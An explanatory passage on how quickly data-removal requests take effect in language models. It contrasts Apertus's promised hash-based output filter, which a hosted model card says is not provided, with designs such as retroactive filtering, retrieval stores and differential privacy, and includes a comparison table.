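The developers of Apertus planned to pass on deletion requests through an output filter. In their use policy, quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, they promise a file of hashes that users can apply to the model's output to remove personal data, and advise users to download the latest file every six months. But a copy of the model card hosted by FriendliAI reads "Currently no output filter is provided."

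Even users who installed such a filter would get limited protection from it. A hash matches only an exact string, so a phone number with different spacing could get through. If the file contained hashes of phone numbers, anyone could hash every possible number and find out which ones people had asked to remove.

Differential privacy doesn't depend on what users install, because its guarantee applies to the parameters themselves and holds whatever downloaders do with them, unless they train on the item again. Filtering out refused data also works for published models, but only if the refusal arrives before training. A retrieval store stays under the operator's control if only the model is published.

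### How long a refusal takes

| Design | When a new refusal takes effect | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retroactive filtering | At the next training run with an updated list | Existing models and copies on other sites |
| Openly licensed corpus | In the next version of the dataset, if the curator agrees | Copies that others may keep using under the licence |
| Retrieval store | At the next question after deletion | Summaries and saved answers |
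| Detachable module | At once for a whole dataset; after retraining the module for one item | Copies in other modules |
| Revocable data trained on last | After the developer repeats the last stage | Copies in the earlier data |
| Differential privacy | The limit applies from the start, with no further removal | A limited influence, larger for repeated items |
| Output filter for published parameters | When each user installs the new file, if ever | The data's full influence on the model |

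The delay can be much longer than the table implies. A newspaper that first refused AI crawlers in February 2025 had waited 17 months when Apertus 1.5 was released, still using the old list.
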